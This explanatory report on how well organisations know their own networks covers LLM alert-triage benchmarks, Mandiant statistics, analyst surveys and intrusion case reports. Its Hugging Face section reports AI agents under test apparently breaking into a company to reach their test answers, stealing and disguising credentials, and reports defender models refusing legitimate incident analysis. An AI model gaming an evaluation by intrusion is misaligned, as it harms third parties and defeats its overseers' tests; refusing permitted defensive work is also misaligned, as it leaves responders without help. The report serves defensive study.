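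The gap between 93.9% and 3.8% doesn't measure the value of a hint, because Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 and some of its answers may have come from memory. But the two results suggest that models are much better at following up a lead than at finding one. A baseline could supply the leads. Hopper's nine alerts a day concern particular accounts and machines, and a model could investigate them for a few dollars.

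### Models that suspect everyone

A model that checks alerts is also a detector, so it has its own false positive rate. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, measured this rate for five models from 2025. The researchers come from two universities and Google, which makes two of the models. In one test, they used a public set of logs from a large simulated attack and split the logs into blocks of 400 lines.

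| AI model | Attacks recognised | Honest blocks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 (8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 (8%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 5 | 24 of 145 (17%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 115 of 145 (79%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 116 of 145 (80%) |

The 145 honest blocks cover only 400 seconds of activity on individual machines, so even GPT-5 raised a false alarm about every 33 seconds. That rate is too high for a model that reads all activity. The researchers intended the model to check alerts from another detector, and they chose half of the honest blocks because a detector had already wrongly flagged something in them.

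In that role, GPT-5 would be useful but not sufficient. Suppose it checked the example company's 1,010 daily alerts, kept all ten true ones and wrongly kept 8% of the false ones. About 93 alerts would remain, of which one in nine would be real, up from one in a hundred. But this assumes the model would never dismiss a real attack, and five attacks are far too few to establish that.

The models' explanations suggest that they flagged so much as suspicious because they gave great weight to odd names and bursts of activity. The prompts described the task and the log format, but not what was normal on those machines. A new employee with only this information might also be alarmed by a strangely named program that copies thousands of files at two in the morning, because they wouldn't know, as the example company does, that it is the backup.

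The models did worst at spotting lateral movement. The best found 7 of 19 moves between machines, and GPT-5 found one. The models read short extracts, without the wider login record that Hopper uses to reconstruct a chain of logins. Newer models are probably better at this, but they would still need that record.

### Models that write detection rules

A company can also use AI to write rules that an ordinary program applies to every session. This is cheaper than having a model read all the telemetry, and people can check a rule before switching it on.

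Microsoft, which sells security monitoring products, has built a test of this skill around its own log tools. In *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a model receives a description of an attack, finds a relevant published report, explores logs from a simulation of the attack, and writes a rule to detect it. About two thirds of the score depends on the finished rule and the rest on the steps leading to it. The best of 16 model configurations, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.637 out of 1. An earlier test on Microsoft logs, *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), asked models to follow chains of evidence between related events instead of writing rules, and its best score was 0.606.

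Scores in *CTI-REALM* depended heavily on how many records a rule had to connect. They averaged 0.585 on Linux machines, where many attacks consisted of a single step, but 0.282 on cloud services, where every attack had several steps and left traces in different logs. The models had access to all of these logs, so the difficulty was in working out how the records were related.

In one of two further experiments on whether extra knowledge helps, the researchers took away the published reports about attackers' methods, and the scores of the five best models fell by between 0.08 and 0.15. Much of that fall was automatic, because an eighth of the marks were for finding the right report. The quality of the rules fell by no more than 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

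In the other, they gave a small model, GPT-5 mini, notes by human experts on how to write and correct rules. Its score rose from 0.371 to 0.432, which closed a third of the gap to the full GPT-5. The gain could easily be ordinary variation, because GPT-5 mini had scored 0.451 without any notes in the main test, so it is weak evidence that knowledge can partly make up for a weaker model. The notes also contained general advice on writing rules, which an attacker could read too, and no facts about a particular network.

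Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test detection against a long baseline or on as much telemetry as a real company produces. Their logs cover one to three days. A model can't learn from three days of records that a quarterly accounts job is harmless, or that nobody in marketing has connected to the database all year.

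## Field statistics and surveys on how well defenders know their systems

Dropbox had 15 months of login records and a security team that knew which connections to ignore. Field statistics give some idea of how well other organisations know their systems, though most come from organisations that had already suffered a break-in.

### Who notices the intruder

The longest-running figures are from Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for its clients and has published statistics on them since 2010. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers more than 500,000 hours of work on intrusions in 2025.

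| Year | Median dwell time, days | Victims who found the intruder themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | 6% |
| 2014 | 205 | 31% |
| 2017 | 101 | 62% |
| 2020 | 24 | 59% |
| 2022 | 16 | 37% |
| 2024 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 52% |

The 97% fall in dwell time since 2011 may overstate how much defence has improved. Between 2017 and 2025, dwell time fell by 86%, but the share of victims who found the intruder themselves also fell. In the summary *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant vice president Kutscher (2026) takes the latest rise in that share, from 43% to 52%, as a sign that organisations are getting better at seeing what happens on their networks. That may be right, but the share was already 53% in 2016 and again in 2021.

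Dwell time can fall without detection improving, because many attackers now announce themselves. Suppose ten companies each have an intruder they would take 60 days to notice. If six of the intruders switch to ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, and leave a ransom note on day five, the median dwell time falls from 60 days to five.

In 2025, victims learned of the intrusion from the attacker in 14% of Mandiant's cases and 44% of its ransomware cases, according to the executive edition of its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Google Cloud reports how long intruders went undetected (dwell time) in 2024.

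| Who raised the alarm | Share of cases, 2025 | Median dwell time, 2024 | Median dwell time, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | 52% | 10 days | 9 days |
| An outsider, such as the police or a security company | 34% | 26 days | 26 days |
| The attacker | 14% | 5 days | 7 days |

Mandiant also reports that the median for all external notifications rose from 11 days to 25. The 11-day figure seems to combine notifications from outsiders with those from attackers. The 25-day figure probably excludes attackers, since it is so close to the figure for outsiders alone. If so, the rise comes from a change in what Mandiant counted.

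The cases that victims discovered themselves are better evidence of improvement. Their median time to detection fell from 57.5 days in 2017 to nine in 2025. Ransom notes can't explain that fall, because these cases exclude intrusions that the attackers announced. Faster attacks might explain some of it, since intruders who do in two days what used to take two months also reveal themselves sooner.

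All these figures describe organisations that called in an outside firm. A company that catches an intruder within hours may not need Mandiant, so the figures leave out some of the best defenders. They also leave out companies that still haven't noticed their intruder. These omissions bias the figures in opposite directions, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Outsiders can also discover an intrusion without knowing the victim's network, so their 34% doesn't show that they knew the networks better than the owners did. Police who seize a criminal's server, for example, might find a company's files on it. They have seen the attacker's side of the intrusion, which the company's own telemetry doesn't show.

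### When the records run out

In 2025 the median dwell time was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who got jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Mandiant describes 90 days as the standard period for keeping logs. A company that follows this standard would learn of more than half of such intrusions only after deleting the logs of how they began.

Some of the longest intrusions don't produce the usual records. Spies have installed a hidden program called BRICKSTORM on routers and similar devices, which can't run the monitoring software that companies put on laptops and servers. Cases involving BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. Even a company that keeps its laptop records indefinitely could have no trace of an intruder who stayed on the router.

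Criminals after quick money present the opposite problem. One group often breaks in and passes its access to another, which steals data or installs ransomware. The median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The second group may not use them straight away, so the company can have longer than 22 seconds to respond. But a minor malware alert that an analyst sets aside until next week may have been the only early warning.

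These cases can't show how defenders fare against autonomous AI attackers. Mandiant found that criminals and spies used AI for research, deception and writing malware in 2025, but it doesn't consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches.

### Machines missing from the inventory

Mandiant warns that organisations often install routers and other network devices, then forget them and leave them out of their inventories, but it gives no figure for how often this happens. A survey of security managers wouldn't produce a reliable figure, because managers can't report devices they don't know about.

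An auditor can better estimate how many machines an inventory omits by comparing it with a network scan. Suppose the example company's inventory lists 1,000 machines, and a scan finds 950, of which 900 are in the inventory and 50 are not. The scan found 90% of the listed machines. If it is equally good at finding unlisted ones, there are about 56 of those in total, and about six are missing from both the inventory and the scan.

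The true number could easily be higher, since a forgotten machine is more likely to be switched off or hidden behind a firewall during the scan. The 100 listed machines that the scan missed need checking too, because the company may have thrown some of them away years ago.

Even a complete list is of limited use if its details are wrong, as Hopper's missed attacks at Dropbox showed.

### What analysts keep in their heads

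Organisations know much about their networks that was never recorded in an inventory. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, where teams watch for and investigate alarms, and interviewed 21 at seven centres. Of the 20 surveyed, 17 agreed that knowing the state of the network is important for judging whether an alert is accurate, and nobody disagreed. Fifteen agreed that keeping up with changes to the network is difficult but necessary.

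The 99% in the title is one analyst's figure for the share of alarms that are false. One survey respondent reported that one alert in 100 was a real threat, and another reported 50 in 200. The interviews are more useful for explaining what people mean by a false alarm. Most false alarms are what one interviewee called benign triggers, where the detector correctly finds what it was designed to find, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for the activity.

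For example, one centre had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a command for deleting part of a database, so every sale set off an attack alarm. The analysts couldn't switch the alarm off, because a real attack might use the same words.

A capable AI model could probably solve that puzzle by looking at the customer's website. Other explanations were harder to find. At another centre, analysts saw a flood of unusual traffic and asked the network team, who sat next to them but didn't know what it was. The traffic came from a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling the analysts. In a third case, analysts investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company before learning that the customer had just bought that company.

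Five of the seven centres monitored other organisations' networks for a fee, which splits the home-ground advantage between the centre and its customer. The centre's analysts see the alarms, while the customer keeps the network diagrams and the power to make changes. One analyst said some customers' diagrams were classified, so the people judging the alarms might never see them. Another said his centre had no authority to cut off a connection. At one of the in-house centres, an analyst with a question could ask the manager sitting a metre away.

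The researchers interviewed people at centres they could reach through their contacts, mostly in the UK and the security industry, so the study can't show how common these problems are. It does suggest a way to reduce them. The base-rate calculation treats every false alarm as a separate event, but a benign trigger may go off hundreds of times for the same reason. Recording that reason once, with enough detail to distinguish it from an attack, could save analysts from rediscovering it.

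Analysts may find it hard to explain their decisions, however. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) found that analysts often recognised real threats but struggled to give accurate reasons based on the evidence. A company that wants an AI model to take over this work can give it every diagram and log, but can't easily pass on knowledge that its staff can't put into words. The company may also lose that knowledge, without realising it existed, when an experienced analyst leaves.

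### Why a known weakness stays unfixed

Outdated versions of Java, a widely used programming platform, were a particularly common benign trigger. The alarms correctly identified the software as vulnerable, but many companies kept it anyway, sometimes because an old system depended on it. These companies had the vulnerability on record and received regular reminders of it.

Dave Chismon's September 2026 post for the NCSC bases an explanation on Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. An attacker needs to know whether it has a working way to exploit a flaw, or how to avoid detection, and it usually finds out quickly whether a method worked. Martin reports that Chismon thinks automated tools handle such clear signals well.

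Defenders seldom get such a clear answer. If the example company blocks a connection and no break-in follows, it may never know whether the block prevented one, but it will find out quickly if the block stops customers from paying. Chismon gives the examples of an update that takes down remote access and a firewall rule that breaks part of the business. He concludes that a person has to weigh each change and take responsibility for the result.

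*Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) lists the political problems the NCSC has in mind. Someone has to find the money to replace an old server, agree a time to install updates, or approve a firewall change when nobody is certain what it might break. Heaton, who advises businesses on technology, points out that a director could settle some of these in an afternoon.

A company can leave a weakness alone even when fixing it is worthwhile. Suppose that removing the backup account's access to the database has a 5% chance of stopping the backups, which would cost £200,000. Suppose also that leaving the access in place carries a 1% chance of a break-in this year that would cost £2 million. Removing the access would cost the company £10,000 on average and save it £20,000, so the company should remove it.

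But the administrator who approves the change would take all the blame if the backups failed, and perhaps a quarter of the blame for a break-in. Weighted by the administrator's share of the blame, the change adds £10,000 in expected losses and prevents only £5,000, so the administrator leaves the account's access in place. If AI raises the chance of a break-in to 3%, the losses prevented rise to £15,000, and even a cautious administrator should approve the change.

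The company could act before the danger grows by testing the change on a copy of the backup system and finding out what else depends on the account. If that cut the chance of an outage from 5% to 1%, the cost in blame would fall to £2,000, and the administrator would have good reason to go ahead. So Flake's maxim draws the line too sharply. Some political problems persist because nobody knows what a change will break, and better knowledge of the system can make them much easier to solve.

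Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts. The NCSC suggests judging the risk of an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. On those criteria, the example company could probably let a program suspend the payroll clerk's account after a suspicious login, since at worst the clerk would lose an hour's work. Letting the same program disable the backup account would be much riskier, because several systems might depend on that account.

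Old equipment is another obstacle, one that has little to do with blame. Makers no longer issue fixes for some of it, so owners have to replace it or arrange new support, as an NCSC official explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. In a November 2026 news release, *Cyber chief*, the NCSC said "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed to longstanding weaknesses.

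Attacks sometimes begin before a fix exists. According to Kutscher, the first attack on a flaw comes an average of seven days before the fix is released. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could account for much of that average. But even a company that installs every update immediately needs some other way to limit what an intruder can reach.

### Familiar weaknesses, found faster

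In November 2026, Chismon and two colleagues followed up his earlier post in NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. They reported that the agency had seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers ran ready-made programs such as ARTEX, which Roh and colleagues had tested against their decoys, and combined them with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones.

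*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the post at length. According to the NCSC, the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the agents used tools a typical attacker could already get. But the agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run. They could now find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

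Earlier that month, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned that attackers could now exploit weaknesses that organisations had "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At that point, experts had not seen exploitation rise as sharply as the discovery of new flaws. The two accounts are consistent if attackers were mainly using AI to find old mistakes that nobody had corrected.

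The NCSC thinks good security practice could have prevented nearly every incident it has seen. In some cases a company had postponed an update, so it knew about the weakness and needed somebody to approve the fix. In others it had forgotten a key and needed to search its own systems, perhaps with the same kind of AI agent that the attackers use. The agency doesn't say how many cases were of each kind, so it is hard to tell whether defenders would gain more from better records or from quicker decisions.

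The agency also finds these attacks noisy and therefore easy to detect, although it expects that future tools may be stealthier. The attacks it sees are probably noisier than average, because it is less likely to learn of quiet ones. Even a noisy attack could finish before anyone responds, since in Mandiant's 2025 cases, victims who found the intruder themselves took a median of nine days to do so.

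## Case reports: intrusions in which the defender's knowledge worked or failed

Reports on individual intrusions can show what Mandiant's median of nine days doesn't, such as whether an alarm went off and nobody answered it or there was no alarm at all. A few are detailed enough to show what the defender could have known, what it had on record and what it acted on.

### The State Department's "Big Yellow Taxi"

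In May and June 2023, spies linked to the Chinese government broke into the Microsoft-hosted email accounts of 22 organisations and 503 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major incidents for the US government.

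When people sign in to their email, Microsoft issues them a token, a digital pass that it signs with a secret key. The spies had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016, so they could make their own tokens. The key should have worked only for personal accounts, but a flaw in the email service let it open organisations' accounts too. The spies did not need passwords or access to a victim's own computers.

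On 15 June, staff at the State Department's security centre noticed unusual access to the department's mail. The next day, a Friday, a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The staff had listed every application that opened the department's mailboxes and written rules to flag departures from that baseline. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before. The staff rated the alert as only moderately serious, but they investigated it, called Microsoft that day, and worked through a holiday weekend.

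By Monday the defenders had confirmed that the spies had opened six accounts. They also saw that the accounts' owners were all helping to prepare the secretary of state's trip to Beijing. An outside analyst with the same logs might have missed that connection.

The alert relied on a log of every access to a mailbox, which Microsoft provided only to customers with a more expensive licence. Few, if any, of the other victims had it. The Commerce Department, which didn't, learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft then switched on the extra logging, but this recorded only new activity. Microsoft at first dated the theft of Commerce's data to 21 June, and later found that the spies had got in on 6 June.

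| Defender | Could have known | Had on record | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | Which applications normally open its mailboxes | Every access to a mailbox | Its own alert, on 16 June |
| Commerce Department | The same about its own mailboxes | No detailed access log from before Microsoft's warning | Microsoft's warning, on 23 June |
| Microsoft | Which tokens its own system had issued | Signs of the spies' activity since May | State's call, on 16 June |

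The two departments faced the same spies on the same service in the same month, which is about as close to an experiment as a case report gets. State told the FBI that the spies had been in its mailboxes since 13 June, so it noticed them within about two days. At Commerce the spies had 17 days. Besides the log, State had analysts with three years' experience of odd mailbox activity. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations studied this log in any detail. Buying the licence would not have helped Commerce much if nobody had written a rule to search the log.

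The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also reproduced the part of the attack that copied email, and concluded that the spies could not have avoided leaving entries in the log. In Peter Swire's terms, the log was a hidden camera. Few of the victims had paid to have this logging turned on.

### What Microsoft missed

Microsoft could have caught the spies without a baseline. It alone knew which tokens its identity system had issued, and any token the system had not issued had to be a forgery. The board thinks an automatic check for tokens that didn't match Microsoft's own way of making them would probably have stopped or exposed the intrusion. The board also found that other cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked.

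The stolen key should have been useless by then, because Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft had been replacing such keys by hand, and it stopped doing so that year after a major outage linked to the process. It also had no system to warn staff that a key was getting old. Halvar Flake's maxim about political problems applies to the decision to stop replacing keys, since everyone noticed the outage, while the old key caused no visible trouble for two years.

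For ten days after the State Department's call, Microsoft assumed that the spies had used ordinary methods, such as stolen passwords. On Microsoft's early advice, the NCSC spent two days collecting British victims' phones and other devices, which turned out to be a dead end. On 26 June Microsoft discovered that somebody was making tokens with its key.

State could detect the intrusion but couldn't end it, because only Microsoft could cancel the key. Between 24 and 27 June, Microsoft cancelled the key and the access the spies had already gained with it. If Microsoft's first report to Commerce gave the right date, the spies were still taking that department's email on 21 June, five days after State raised the alarm. As with the monitoring centres that watch other companies' networks, the home-ground advantage was split between the customer, which knew how its staff used email, and the provider,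 which knew how the service worked and could change it.

After Microsoft cancelled the key, its own systems no longer signed anything with it, so every further attempt to use it came from the spies. The key had in effect become a honeytoken, which helped Microsoft work out which accounts the spies had reached.

Microsoft still doesn't know how the spies got the key. Its staff drew up 46 hypotheses, including one that involved a quantum computer, and were still investigating nine months later. In September 2023 the company published a probable explanation. It soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of it, but didn't correct the post until March 2024. Microsoft lacked the logs that might have settled the question, and has promised "even more robust sensors and logs" (Fortune, 2024), which should help with future thefts.

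Microsoft also struggled to pass on what it did know. It had a list of everyone whose account the spies had targeted, but some victims mistook its messages for spam. Don Bacon, a congressman, thought an email telling him to change his password looked fraudulent. He changed the password anyway, without using the link in the email, and learned from the FBI a month later that somebody had broken into his account.

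### Equifax

Equifax, a US company that keeps credit records, also failed to get a warning to the right people, in this case its own staff. A serious flaw in Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building web applications, became public on 7 March 2017. The US government warned Equifax the next day, and on 9 March Equifax told its staff to install the fix. But its list of administrators who should receive such warnings was out of date, as TechTarget's *What the GAO Report missed about the Equifax data breach* notes. Nobody installed the fix on the website where consumers disputed errors in their records.

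Attackers started scanning Equifax's systems for the flaw within two days of its announcement and quickly found it, according to Dark Reading's *GAO Says Equifax Missed Flaws, Intrusion in Massive Breach* (2018). When Equifax scanned its own systems on 15 March, it found nothing. This is an example of Rob Joyce's claim, because outsiders knew something about the network that its owner had looked for and missed.

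A clean scan can mislead a company that doesn't know what it runs. Suppose a company thinks there is a 60% chance that it has the faulty toolkit somewhere, and its scanner would find it 80% of the time. After a clean scan, the chance that the toolkit is there is still 23%. A reliable list of what each website was built with would be better evidence than the scan, and it would also show whom to warn. Equifax had no complete inventory. A 2015 audit had already documented this and found that the company relied on an "honor system" for installing updates, but nobody had done a follow-up audit.

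Accounts differ on when the break-in began. Virsec, a security company, gives 10 March, based on a congressional report. SecurityWeek's *Attackers Made 9,000 Unauthorized Database Queries in Equifax Hack* gives mid-May, as does the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. The earlier date is probably when attackers first tried the flaw, and the later one when the theft began. Either way, Equifax had more than nine weeks between the government's warning and the start of the theft.

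The attackers then went unnoticed for 76 days. Equifax's system for inspecting network traffic needed a valid digital certificate to read encrypted traffic, and the certificate had expired. Security Affairs quotes the GAO's finding that inspection resumed when an administrator replaced the certificate. Equifax discovered the break-in that July. By then the attackers had taken personal information on at least 145.5 million people, according to GAO's *Data Protection* (2018).

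A broken detector is easy to overlook because it produces no alerts, just like a working detector when there are no intruders. The example company could guard against this by sending a harmless simulated attack through its network each morning and checking that the alarm goes off. It would then learn of an expired certificate within a day. The company needs only a list of the alarms that are supposed to work, and no knowledge of attackers, to run this test.

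The attackers made about 9,000 queries to 51 databases, or roughly 118 a day. A busy website might make more than that in a minute, so a detector that counted queries would probably have missed them. The number of databases was a better clue. A website for disputing credit records presumably doesn't need most of the 51, and a rule limiting it to the ones it needed could have blocked the rest. Equifax had not separated the databases, and one held unencrypted passwords for others. These facts were all in the company's own settings and files, and the attackers found them there before the company did.

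### Log4j

Equifax had trouble finding a flaw in one toolkit. In December 2021, organisations worldwide had a similar problem with Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to write their logs. A newly disclosed flaw let an outsider take over many of these programs by getting them to log specially written text. A fix was available almost at once, but organisations spent weeks or months finding where they used the component.

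An ordinary inventory is little help in finding Log4j. The example company's list might show that it owns the backup software, but not that the software includes a reporting tool that contains Log4j. The company can search the source code of programs it wrote itself. For everything else, it has to either search its own machines for copies of Log4j, some of which may be packed inside other files, or ask the supplier, who may have to ask another supplier.

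An attacker can find vulnerable programs without the inventory by sending the same text to every program it can reach and waiting to see which ones respond. A flaw like this therefore removes much of the advantage of owning the system unless the company already has a list of the components in its software. With such a list, the first day's work is a search of a few minutes.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

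Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. From 9 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked it, apparently because they had worked out that it might hold the answers to their test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how AI agents ran the attack from start to finish and how the company detected and analysed it largely with its own AI.

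Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, according to the summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That is an average of one every 22 seconds over four and a half days. Some of the actions took place on other companies' systems, and the agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's own, according to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*.

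Hugging Face used AI models to sort through its telemetry and says it discovered the intrusion by connecting several signals. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the Italian technology firm noze, summarizes the later report less favorably. It says several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or connected them while the agents were moving through the network. Both accounts can be true if Hugging Face connected the signals late. The company says it detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and it cut the agents off on Monday 13 July, so it probably understood what was happening that day or shortly before.

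The weekend may explain some of the delay. By noze's daily counts, two thirds of the recovered actions took place on the Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that this had not happened reliably before. Hugging Face and the State Department may have had equally good telemetry, but somebody at State was expected to act on it, and a moderate alert there on a Friday had kept people at work all weekend.

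An old set-up mistake at Hugging Face had also given one shared account administrator rights over several groups of internal machines, and the agents got hold of that account. This is the same kind of link as the example company's backup account, which can open the database. Hugging Face could have found it with an attack graph at any time before July.

### Records that were hard to read

Hugging Face owed much of its detailed reconstruction to luck. While stopping the attack, its staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base, and matched them against the platform's own records. A victim without the attacker's logs would have had a much less complete picture, so the 17,600 actions are a poor measure of what Hugging Face could have learned from its telemetry alone.

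The agents had also disguised much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets in that traffic, and investigators found the rest after working out how to decode it. A company that changed only the passwords found by such a search would leave the other three quarters of the stolen ones working. Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials and then began to replace others as a precaution.

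There were too many actions to review by hand in a reasonable time, so Hugging Face used AI models, which did the analysis in hours. It estimates that the work would normally have taken days. The first models it tried, Anthropic's Opus and Fable according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model that they could run on their own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in the logs inside the company.

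The attacking models did not have this difficulty, because OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks for the purposes of the test. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. That seems sensible, although a small company might find it easier to arrange access through an outside investigator.

The agents did little damage. They read five datasets that appeared to contain test solutions, along with some records of searches, but no other customer content. The small damage is weak evidence of how well the defence worked, because the agents seem to have been looking for nothing else. Most of their actions failed, and an employee told Forlini that every destructive command they sent to the cloud service was only a request to simulate the result. Criminals with the same access for two and a half days could have done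 far more harm.

Hugging Face also couldn't tell from its records who was responsible. In its first disclosure, it said it didn't know which model had powered the attack, and five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had. Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI realised this only after Hugging Face had gone public, when OpenAI employees started to see signs in their own systems over the weekend of 18 July. OpenAI presumably had the best records of what its models had been doing, so it is another example of an organisation that had the facts but didn't connect them in time.

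### Criminals and spies

Much less is public about the victims of attackers who deliberately use AI agents. The NCSC's account covers attacks with ARTEX and similar programs as a group, and gives no details of any particular victim's alarms or response time.

The security company Check Point describes a breach in Mexico in which a single operator attacked nine government agencies and an AI system carried out over 5,000 commands. That averages more than 550 commands per agency, which should have left many traces. But to judge the defence, we would need to know how many of those commands the agencies logged, how many raised an alert, and whether anyone was on duty to read the alerts.

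### How far cases can be trusted

The State Department's alert shows that defenders who know their own systems can catch a skilled, well-funded attacker that a far better equipped provider has missed. Equifax shows that a company can have all the relevant facts and still know less about its network than an outsider does. These cases don't show how often either happens.

One problem with case reports is that quick successes are rarely news, so a smaller share of them is published. Suppose that of 1,000 intrusions in a year, defenders stop 600 within a day, discover 300 much later and never notice the other 100. If one in 100 of the quick successes and one in ten of the late discoveries led to a published report, readers would see six successes and 30 failures. They might conclude that defenders quickly stop 17% of intruders, when the true figure is 60%.

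Now suppose that defenders stop only 300 intrusions, discover 150 late and never notice 550. With the same publishing habits, readers would see three successes and 15 failures, so the success rate would again be 17%. More case reports wouldn't help distinguish these two scenarios, because they differ mainly in the intrusions that nobody found.

Investigators also know the outcome, so they start from the stolen data and work back to the warning that mattered, which then looks as if it should have been obvious. Equifax's administrators presumably received many other warnings that year, most of which came to nothing, and no congressional committee wrote about those. The State Department's case is useful partly because the board recorded that the same rule had raised false alarms before. If the alert of 16 June had been another false alarm, the staff would have spent a holiday weekend on it and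 nobody outside the department would have heard about it.
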